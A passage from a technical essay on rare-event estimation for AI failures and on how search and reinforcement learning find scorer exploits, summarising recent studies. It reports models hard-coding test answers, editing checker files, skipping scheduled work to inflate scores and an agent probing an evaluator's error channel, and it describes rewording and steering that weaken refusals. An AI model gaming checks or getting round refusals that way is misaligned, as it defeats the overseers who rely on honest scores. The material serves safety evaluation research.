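2. Give each draw x above 6 a weight equal to its density under the original distribution divided by its density under the new one. Here the ratio is e^(−x²/2) / e^(−(x−6)²/2), or e^(18−6x). Draws below 6 get a weight of zero.
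3. Average the weights over all the draws, including the zeros.

If the draws are 5.2, 5.7, 6.1 and 6.9, the weights are 0, 0, 8.4 billionths and 0.07 billionths. The estimate is their average, 2.1 billionths, which is about twice the true value. The average is correct in the long run because the new distribution produces x with density q(x) and the weight is p(x)/q(x), so each x contributes p(x), as it would under the original distribution. This works for any new distribution that can produce every failure the original can.

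An accuracy of 10 percent takes about 700 draws instead of 10^11, but the choice of centre matters a great deal.

| Centre of the new distribution | Share of draws above 6 | Draws needed for 10% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain sampling) | 1 in a billion | 100 billion |
| 3 | 0.13% | 94,000 |
| 6 | 50% | 690 |
| 9 | 99.87% | 57,000 |
| 12 | nearly 100% | 35 billion |

With a centre of 12, nearly every draw is a failure, but the estimate is almost useless. A standard normal draw that exceeds 6 usually lies between 6 and 6.5, and the new distribution hardly ever produces draws in that range. A typical run of a thousand draws gives an estimate more than a hundred million times too low, with no sign of the error in the run itself. The ideal new distribution is the original one restricted to failures. Every weight would then equal the probability we want, but we would need to know that probability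 to construct the distribution.

The n-times bound still holds for draws from the new distribution, but it uses the new base rate. With a centre of 6 that rate is one half, so the bound guarantees nothing for two or more draws.

For a language model, the weight of a response is the product of its tokens' ratios. If the new model makes every token of a 200-token response slightly too rare, so that each ratio is 1.05, the weight is about 17,000 instead of the 1 it would be if the models agreed. A few such responses can dominate the estimate.

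Angell and colleagues built their new models by *steering*, which means adding a vector to a model's internal activations. Their vector weakened the model's tendency to refuse. To keep the samples' weights from varying too much, they mixed in the original model's token probabilities or switched back to the original model partway through a response. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, with about 500 being enough for rates near one in 10,000. They checked against 10,000 plain samples per request, so they could not check their estimates for much rarer answers as directly.

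### Multilevel splitting

*Multilevel splitting* replaces one rare event with a series of common ones. To exceed 6, a draw must also exceed 1.28, 2.33, 3.09 and so on, and the probabilities multiply:

Pr(X > 6) = Pr(X > 1.28) × Pr(X > 2.33 given X > 1.28) × … × Pr(X > 6 given X > 5.61).

With nine suitable levels, each factor is about one tenth, and 0.1^9 is one in a billion.

The procedure starts with, say, 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution and keeps the top 100, which lie above about 1.28. It makes ten copies of each and moves every copy a little at random, using moves that would leave the normal distribution unchanged. It cancels any move that takes a copy below 1.28. This gives 1,000 new draws from the region above 1.28, and the top 100 of these lie above about 2.33. By the ninth stage, about a tenth of the draws exceed 6.

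This takes about 9,000 trials if one move per copy is enough. If the copies also become effectively independent, the estimate has a relative error of about 28 percent. Reducing the error to 10 percent takes about 73,000 trials. Importance sampling with a well-chosen centre needs far fewer, but splitting doesn't require knowing in advance where the failures are.

### The cross-entropy method

The *cross-entropy method* uses early draws to choose the new distribution for importance sampling. In the normal example, it draws 1,000 numbers, takes the top tenth, and moves the centre to their average, weighted as in importance sampling. It then draws from the new distribution and repeats. The centre moves from 0 to about 1.8, 3.3, 4.8 and 6.2. After four rounds, about 700 further draws give an estimate accurate to 10 percent.

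In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) applied the method to simple mathematics problems. Each of nine templates had about 100,000 versions with different names and numbers, and a model failed on a version if a majority vote over several of its answers was wrong or tied. The failures were highly concentrated. In one template, 82 percent of the failures of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. Sampling such values more often required up to 156 times fewer model runs than uniform sampling. The gain was much smaller elsewhere. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on another template, it rose from 3.7 times with votes over 4 answers to 16 times with votes over 16, because larger votes remove random mistakes and leave the systematic ones.

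This version learns only from complete failures, so a round without any leaves the sampling distribution unchanged. Kim and colleagues excluded combinations of model and template with too few failures to study, and their precise estimates are for rates of roughly one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. A one-in-a-billion failure would almost never appear in the early rounds, so the method would have nothing to learn from.

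### Why these methods need a graded signal

Splitting can start from ordinary draws because a draw of 3 is closer to 6 than a draw of 1 is. But if a tester records only whether each of the coding assistant's programs deletes the customer list, the first thousand programs will almost certainly all score zero. Any choice of a "top tenth" would then be arbitrary, and splitting would work no better than plain sampling.

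Intermediate steps toward the failure can supply the missing signal. Suppose one program in 1,000 opens the live customer list, one in 1,000 of those writes to it, and one in 1,000 of those leaves it empty. Testing 10,000 programs at each of these three stages would then give a rough estimate of the one-in-a-billion rate, if the tester can generate varied new programs from those that pass each stage.

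In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) explain that a perfect signal would be the probability that a partly written response will end in failure. The tester doesn't have this signal, because before the first token it equals the rate they want to estimate. The paper therefore uses an imperfect substitute, such as whether an agent issues a delete command, when the actual failure also requires the agent to have gained special permissions. A substitute that also favours harmless responses wastes some samples. One that overlooks some ways to fail is worse, because the few samples that fail in those ways get enormous weights, or the run misses those failures entirely.

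One method trains a copy of the model to produce the event more often and penalizes the copy for relying on only a few ways of producing it. Researchers tested it on more than 300 events with GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2, some as rare as one in a billion. For events that depended on particular tokens appearing, with rates between one in ten million and one in a billion, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, with training included. For GPT-2 and events rarer than one in ten million, 128 samples per estimate kept 95 percent of estimates within 1.2 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 16, which is accurate enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion. These events suit the method, though, because the probability a model assigns to a token provides a graded signal at every step.

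*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a score on complete texts both to define rare events and to guide sampling. When Yang and colleagues tried this method on their own events, it found none rarer than about one in 100,000. They attribute this to the method's reliance on small changes to existing texts, which makes isolated kinds of failure hard to discover.

Whether splitting is worthwhile can also depend on the quality of the signal. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) had a small model write many stories in parallel. At regular intervals, their method sorted the unfinished stories into groups, copied stories in sparse groups and dropped stories from crowded ones. It adjusted the stories' weights so that each group's total weight stayed unchanged, which made the estimate correct on average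 however the stories were grouped. The target was a toxic continuation of a harmless opening, which plain sampling found at a rate of 1.24 in 100,000.

| How the method grouped unfinished stories | Efficiency compared with plain sampling | Runs that estimated a rate of zero |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.18 | 91% |
| By their toxicity score so far | 0.38 | 6% |
| By the model's internal activations, then by toxicity score | 2.16 | 3% |

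Toxicity scores are a poor guide early on, when most stories still look harmless. Grouping by score alone made 97 percent of the final stories toxic, compared with 77 percent for the best method, but it gave worse estimates. Frequent failures don't ensure an accurate estimate, as the normal distribution centred on 12 also showed. Even the best grouping only about doubled the efficiency, and the estimates from its 40 runs had a standard deviation larger than the rate itself.

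### Why exponential reweighting fails under heavy tails

Shifting the centre from 0 to 6 is an example of *exponential reweighting*, a standard way to choose the new distribution. It multiplies the original density at x by e^(tx), then divides by the average of e^(tX) so that the total probability is 1. For a standard normal, t = 6 gives the normal centred on 6. If X has a heavy upper tail, that average is infinite for every positive t, so the reweighted distribution doesn't exist.

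Other new distributions can still work. For a power law with tail exponent 2 and minimum 1, a draw has a one-in-a-billion chance of exceeding about 31,600. About 2,800 draws from a power law with exponent 0.1 are enough to estimate that chance with 10 percent error.

Sums are harder because of the single-big-jump principle. A new distribution that makes every part moderately larger will often produce a high total, but rarely one caused by a single huge part, so the weights are very uneven. Splitting also works poorly if the jump comes without warning. If a program works normally until its last line overwrites the customer list, a score based on the earlier lines can't detect that the program is close to failure.

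### Rare outputs of small language models

In early applications to AI, Uesato and colleagues studied rare failures in autonomous driving in 2018, and Webb and colleagues later applied multilevel splitting to computer vision. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton tested methods for estimating how often a language model's top choice for the next token would be a given token. They used models with one, two or four layers and eight kinds of random input. To have known rates to check the estimates against, they ran each model on 4.3 billion inputs of each kind, then selected tokens with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

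Two of the methods used importance sampling, guided by how changes to the input would affect the target token's score. A third split the model's internal activations into two uncorrelated parts and recombined them in every pairing, which turned 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. This method doesn't require finding an input that produces the token, but it assumes that the two parts are independent. Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by recombination. Fitting a normal distribution to the gap between the target token's score and the top score was barely better than guessing the same rate for every token.

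Wu and Hilton still see a reason to pursue methods that don't search for examples. If a model computed a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody could find an input that gives a chosen output, but they could easily estimate that output's probability by treating the hash as random. Wu and Hilton also acknowledge that their test is very different from realistic failures, which usually involve many tokens or actions in the outside world.

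In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) applied splitting to the same test. Their graded signal was the gap between the target token's score and the highest score of any other token. They moved samples through the continuous space of internal activations instead of making small changes to text. For the rarest tokens, the importance sampling methods often found no examples and returned zero, while recombination tended to overestimate. Splitting was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token. Parulekar and Liu suggest that the method that overestimates might be preferable for a cautious safety audit.

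Splitting relied on a distribution fitted to the activations, and a normal distribution typically gave about five times the tuning error of a heavier-tailed Student's t. The worst underestimates occurred where the fitted tail didn't match the real activations. The reference rates are also imprecise for the rarest tokens. A one-in-a-billion token appears about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its measured rate has a standard error of about half its value.

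### Forecasting from hundreds of queries to 90,000

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate to rare failures instead of generating them. For each query they test, they measure the probability p that the model's answer shows some harmful behaviour. From these values, they estimate the largest p among many more queries than they tested.

The method converts each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and assumes that the upper tail of these scores behaves like that of a Gumbel distribution. The score that one query in n exceeds then rises linearly with ln n. The method fits this line to the ten highest scores and extends it to larger n. Every tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln p by the same factor.

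Suppose one query in 100 has a p of at least 10^(−6), and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10^(−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the forecast assumes it does so again with each further tenfold step. That gives 10^(−2.7) for one query in 10,000 and 10^(−1.8), or 1.7 percent, for one in 100,000. The forecast is sensitive to small errors in the data. If the value for one in 1,000 were 10^(−4.5), the forecast for one in 100,000 would be 0.3 percent.

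The main experiments concerned instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72 percent were that close and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28 percent must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the Gumbel method.

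Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but misses other wordings. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled complete answers and checked them for a key term. In 75 percent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any query's p would exceed one half.

Like any curve fitted to a tail, the forecast can miss a separate group of queries too rare to appear in the sample. It also assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones, which rules out users adapting to the model's answers. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt.

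Rewording a harmful request can greatly change the chance that a model answers it. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times, without trying to defeat the safety training. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the most effective rewording raised Llama 3.1 8B's estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in 8 million to 28 percent. A user who keeps the wordings that seem to help and varies them further is doing something close to multilevel splitting, and could succeed after far fewer queries than the forecast implies.

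## How much further do step-by-step and gradient search reach?

Best-of-n selection draws every candidate from the same base distribution, so it reaches scores about as rare as one in n. A step-by-step search starts each attempt from the last success, as when a user keeps the wordings that seem to help. The small probabilities of the separate steps then multiply, as in multilevel splitting, so the search can reach rarer scores.

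In the example of programs with 1,000 yes-or-no features, the score counts the yeses, and a random program scores about 500. A climbing search starts from one random program, flips one randomly chosen feature at a time, and keeps the change if the score rises. Rarity in the table, measured in nats, is −ln of the chance that a random program scores at least as high.

| Programs evaluated | Best-of-n: score | Best-of-n: rarity | Climbing: score | Climbing: rarity |
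|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 540 | 5 | 548 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 551 | 7 | 816 | 219 |
| 10,000 | 561 | 10 | 1,000 | 693 |

The climb usually reaches the corner after about 6,800 evaluations, whereas no feasible best-of-n search could reach it. Premise 1 of the bounded-search objection holds for both searches because each examines only a tiny fraction of the possible programs, but premise 2 fails for the climb.

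### Evolutionary and tree search over model outputs

A language model can search in stages by writing several versions of the first paragraph, keeping the one with the highest score, and continuing from there. The n-times bound applies to each stage and multiplies across stages, so keeping the best of four continuations at each of ten stages can make a complete response up to 4^10, or about a million, times as likely. The KL divergence can reach 10 × (ln 4 − ¾), or 6.4 nats, as much as best-of-1,600 selection, though the model writes only as much text as four full responses. Beirami and colleagues note that selecting in blocks generally gives a similar trade-off between reward and KL divergence to selecting among full responses, with an n about ten times smaller.

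Evolutionary search also changes and recombines complete candidates. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search*, argue that this produces text the model would hardly ever write in one go. Nearly all long responses from one model have about the same improbability per token. If that is 0.5 nats, almost every 400-token response has a probability near e^(−200), whether it is good or bad. Splicing parts of two responses can produce text far outside this range, but Xu and colleagues stress that such text need not be correct. The improbability of an exact text is therefore a poor measure of how far a search has got, and the relevant measure is the chance of scoring that high by any route, as in the table above.

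In practice, evolution often gains little over plain sampling. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, replayed 600 runs of three evolutionary methods on five programming and mathematics tasks. An evolved program took about six times as many tokens as an independent sample, because the prompt has to include earlier programs. With token use equalised and programs that exploited the scorer removed, evolution beat sampling by 5 percent or less in 12 of 15 comparisons. It won by 23 to 28 percent in the other three, which all concerned the Heilbronn problem of placing points so that the smallest triangle among them is as large as possible. In that problem, small edits to a good solution keep improving it. At the budgets tested, sampling had nearly stopped improving while evolution was still making progress, so longer searches might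 favour evolution more.

The removed exploits matter more for safety than the margins. On a task about scheduling 300 database transactions, one method's winning program scored five times the baseline by scheduling only three of them. After the audit, that method's advantage over sampling fell from a factor of 5.06 to 1.02. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates scored at its level. Once an evolutionary search finds a flaw that raises the score, it generates new candidates from the programs that exploit it. But another method's 40 winners on the same task all scheduled every transaction, so the methods varied a great deal in their success at finding the flaw.

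Some flaws in a proxy show up without any search. In *Vulcan* (2025), a language model evolved 50 rules for deciding what to keep in a computer's cache. All 50 under-reported how much extra information they stored, and the evaluator still scored the search as an improvement of 3 to 5.1 percent.

### Gradient search over inputs

If the scorer is a neural network, a search can avoid much trial and error by calculating the *gradient*, the direction in which small changes to an input raise the score fastest. In the earlier model with 1,000 independent normal features, the gradient points along the scored direction. One step of length 10 raises the score by 10 standard deviations. About one random program in 10^23 scores that far above the mean. If the score weights all features equally, the step moves each feature by only 0.32 standard deviations.

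Text is harder because a search can't change a word by a small amount. The gradient can still estimate the effect of every possible single-token replacement at once. For a 100-token text and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3.2 million replacements. The search then tests a few of the most promising ones. The estimates can be badly wrong because replacing a token is a large step.

The earlier search for inputs that Starling would rate highly was of this kind. It gained less than two points of score, so most of the 1,340 nats of improbability reflect how strange the text was. Evidence from image models is less reassuring, though it concerns training rather than a search for single inputs. According to *Explore or Converge?* (2026), training image generators by passing a score's gradient back through every stage of generation can produce repetitive structures and exaggerated local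 patterns.

A gradient search also needs access to the scorer's internals and a score that changes smoothly with the input. A test suite that returns only pass or fail provides no gradient.

### Reinforcement learning and the gold-model experiment

In reinforcement learning, each round of answers comes from a model that earlier rounds have changed. If each update shifts a normal distribution of scores by the same amount, the KL divergence from the starting distribution grows with the square of the number of updates, because a shift of s standard deviations produces a divergence of s²/2 nats. A run that moves 1 nat in its first 100 steps would then reach 100 nats after 1,000. Best-of-n selection would need about 10^44 candidates to move that far, and with a billion candidates it moves less than 20 nats.

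Later work on how this affects true value builds on measurements by Gao and colleagues. They used a gold model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90 percent of these labels. They then optimized language models against each proxy, by best-of-n selection and by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score. Because the gold model can score any answer, they could keep measuring true value, as defined by that model, well past the point where it began to fall.

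With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two curves fitted the gold score:

- Best-of-n: d × (α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: d × (α − β ln d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods. α sets the early gain, and β sets how quickly errors offset it. β was smaller for larger proxies. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The team chose the best-of-n curve using searches over up to 1,000 candidates (6 nats), and the curve then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 (10 nats).

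The next table uses invented constants that reproduce the pattern they found, with α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, and α = 0.6 and β = 0.24 for reinforcement learning.

| KL divergence, nats | Candidates best-of-n needs | Best-of-n: gold score | Reinforcement learning: gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 150 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 | 1.01 |
| 16 | 24 million | 0 | 1.07 |
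| 36 | 10^16 | out of reach | 1.02 |
| 100 | 10^44 | out of reach | 0.47 |

Reinforcement learning uses more KL divergence than best-of-n to produce the same gain or the same decline, so KL divergence exaggerates how hard it optimizes. For example, if training makes a model begin every answer with a phrase it used to use one time in 20, KL divergence rises by 3 nats, though both scores may stay the same. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores, they looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much different methods optimize. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) also cites findings that best-of-n often achieves a better win rate than KL-penalized training at the same divergence.

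In these experiments, a KL penalty worked like stopping early, ending the run at a smaller divergence without improving the gold score at any given divergence. Collecting fresh comparisons and retraining the proxy should help more. If a run covers its distance d in k equal legs with a new proxy for each, and the constants stay the same, the curve predicts a gold score higher by β × d × ln k. At 64 nats in the invented example, one retraining halfway would raise the gold score from 0.8 to 2.1. Gao and colleagues derived this formula but didn't test it. They also warned that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that the curves might not hold for models that can.

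A simulation of reinforcement learning can miss the large divergences. Instead of actually training a model, Aouad and colleagues reweighted 8,192 responses to each prompt, which limits the divergence to ln 8,192, or about 9 nats. Their results therefore don't cover the range where real training diverges further than best-of-n.

### Longer runs and other training methods

Overoptimization can also happen without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied three methods that train a language model directly on human preferences between pairs of answers. Using GPT-4's judgments of summaries in place of a gold score, they found the same rise and fall in quality as KL divergence grew, and the curve used for reinforcement learning fitted it well. With loose limits on divergence, models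 often peaked after a quarter of the training data. These methods train on a fixed set of answers, so the models got worse without searching for high-scoring ones.

The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, declined almost immediately, while larger ones held up better. Gao and colleagues had found that the size of the language model made little difference. The results are compatible because in direct training the language model also serves as the reward model, and in both studies larger reward models were less prone to overoptimization.

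Evidence from long runs is limited and mixed. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, describes training a search agent whose reward climbed for 1,302 steps while its accuracy fell. The reward combined five components, and Verma's remedy was to make it depend on a correct answer. *ViCo* (2026) doubled the training of a model that writes code to reproduce charts, to 2,000 steps. The model's reward and GPT-4o's independent ratings rose together, though the ratings slipped slightly, from 3.6 to 3.5, after step 1,500. That reward checked the structure of the chart, which may have left fewer flaws to exploit. Each case is a single project, so neither gives a general rate.

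Other measurements suggest that training mostly selects from what the model could already do. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), from the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, compares models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. Token probabilities barely changed at more than 83 percent of positions in one model and 98 percent in another. Where they did change, training mainly shifted probability among tokens that were already plausible under the original model. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that training raised the success rate of single attempts from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, but reduced the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts.

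This only partly supports the objection, because plausible tokens can add up to a very improbable response. If training changes ten choices in an answer, each to a token that the original model picked 5 percent of the time, together they move the model 10 × ln 20, or 30 nats, from the original. Best-of-n selection would need about 30 trillion candidates to move as far.

### Which exploits can a search climb toward?

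Like multilevel splitting, step-by-step search needs a graded signal. Suppose a task has ten tests, and the coding assistant can cheat by hard-coding the ten expected answers. Each revision rewrites the code for one randomly chosen test and hard-codes its answer one time in ten. If the score counts passed tests and the search keeps every improvement, it will hard-code all ten answers after about 290 revisions. If the score is zero until all ten tests pass, the first nine hard-coded answers don't raise it, so the search has no basis for keeping them. If each attempt instead wrote the whole program from scratch, with a one-in-ten chance of hard-coding each answer, it would take about 10 billion attempts to get all ten.

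Search can exploit many flaws in learned scorers gradually. If a reward model favours long or confident answers, each extra sentence or firmer claim can raise the score a little. Similarly, a scheduler scored on throughput can raise its score a little with each transaction it skips. Some exploits raise the score only when complete, such as one that must gain special permissions, find the test file and overwrite it. Search can't build up to these gradually unless something rewards the earlier steps.

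For an all-or-nothing exploit, reinforcement learning has to produce the first success by chance, just as best-of-n does. A run that samples 256 answers per step would need about 3,900 steps on average to produce a one-in-a-million exploit once. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems with AI judges that sometimes accepted empty answers, such as a lone bracket. In a run without special preparation, the model produced only 5 such answers in 76,800 samples and never learned to exploit the judge.

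They then used fine-tuning to make 14 kinds of empty answer more common before training. For each kind, they multiplied the rate at which the model produced it by the rate at which the judge accepted it, which gives the share of the model's answers that would initially be rewarded for that exploit. In all 12 main runs where exploitation took hold, the first exploit was the one with the highest initial share. Every exploit that took hold in the main runs had an initial share of at least 0.75 percent, and had earned between 234 and 804 rewards before taking hold. Within 300 steps, training amplified exploits that were already fairly common and didn't reach rare ones.

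Difficulty mattered too, because this training method compares each answer with others to the same question. In a group of eight, a rewarded answer gets about seven times as much weight when it is the only one rewarded as when seven are. Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard problems, where a cheat is often the only answer rewarded. *Kevin* (2025) gives the same explanation for cheating by a small model that couldn't write working code for graphics processors.

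Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded 325 training runs on programming problems and found that a model that cheated more at the start could take longer to reach the point where half its answers were cheats. Using more answers per problem brought that point forward, and so did moving from easy problems to hard ones. Lyu and colleagues compared exploits within a run, while Deng and colleagues compared different ways of training, so the starting rate may predict which exploit appears first better than it predicts when exploits appear.

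Earlier training can also teach a model an exploit that it would not have found through reinforcement learning alone. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles and write access to the file that checked the answers. Only two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. One of them, a 3-billion-parameter model, cheated by changing the puzzle's target number, in a file it had to edit anyway. The team then took the models that had not learned to cheat and fine-tuned them on examples from a stronger model, 1.2 percent of which contained cheating. After further reinforcement learning, two of the larger models cheated in 80 to 90 percent of answers at their peak, though Llama 3.1 8B still hardly ever did.

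Developers sometimes create a gradual path themselves. Xu and colleagues have a model break each problem into smaller goals and give partial credit for each, which lets their search progress when complete solutions are too rare to guide it. If the checks on those goals are flawed, the partial credit can guide a search toward cheating.

Capable agents can also find out whether an exploit is worth pursuing. *AgenticEvolve* (2026) describes an audit of 90 program-search runs in which error messages often revealed where the evaluator's files were. No run used those locations or reached the hidden test data. In one run, however, the agent tested whether error messages would come back to it, then used them to return the results of about 150 simulations. The test earned no score, but the agent learned from it that the channel worked.

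If a scorer ignores a harmful side effect, the score doesn't steer a search toward it unless the side effect makes the scored task easier. An agent that completes a task and also deletes an unrelated file scores the same as one that only completes the task. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) identifies such gaps in the checks for two sets of office and app tasks, but its authors know of no comparable study of whether optimization finds them.
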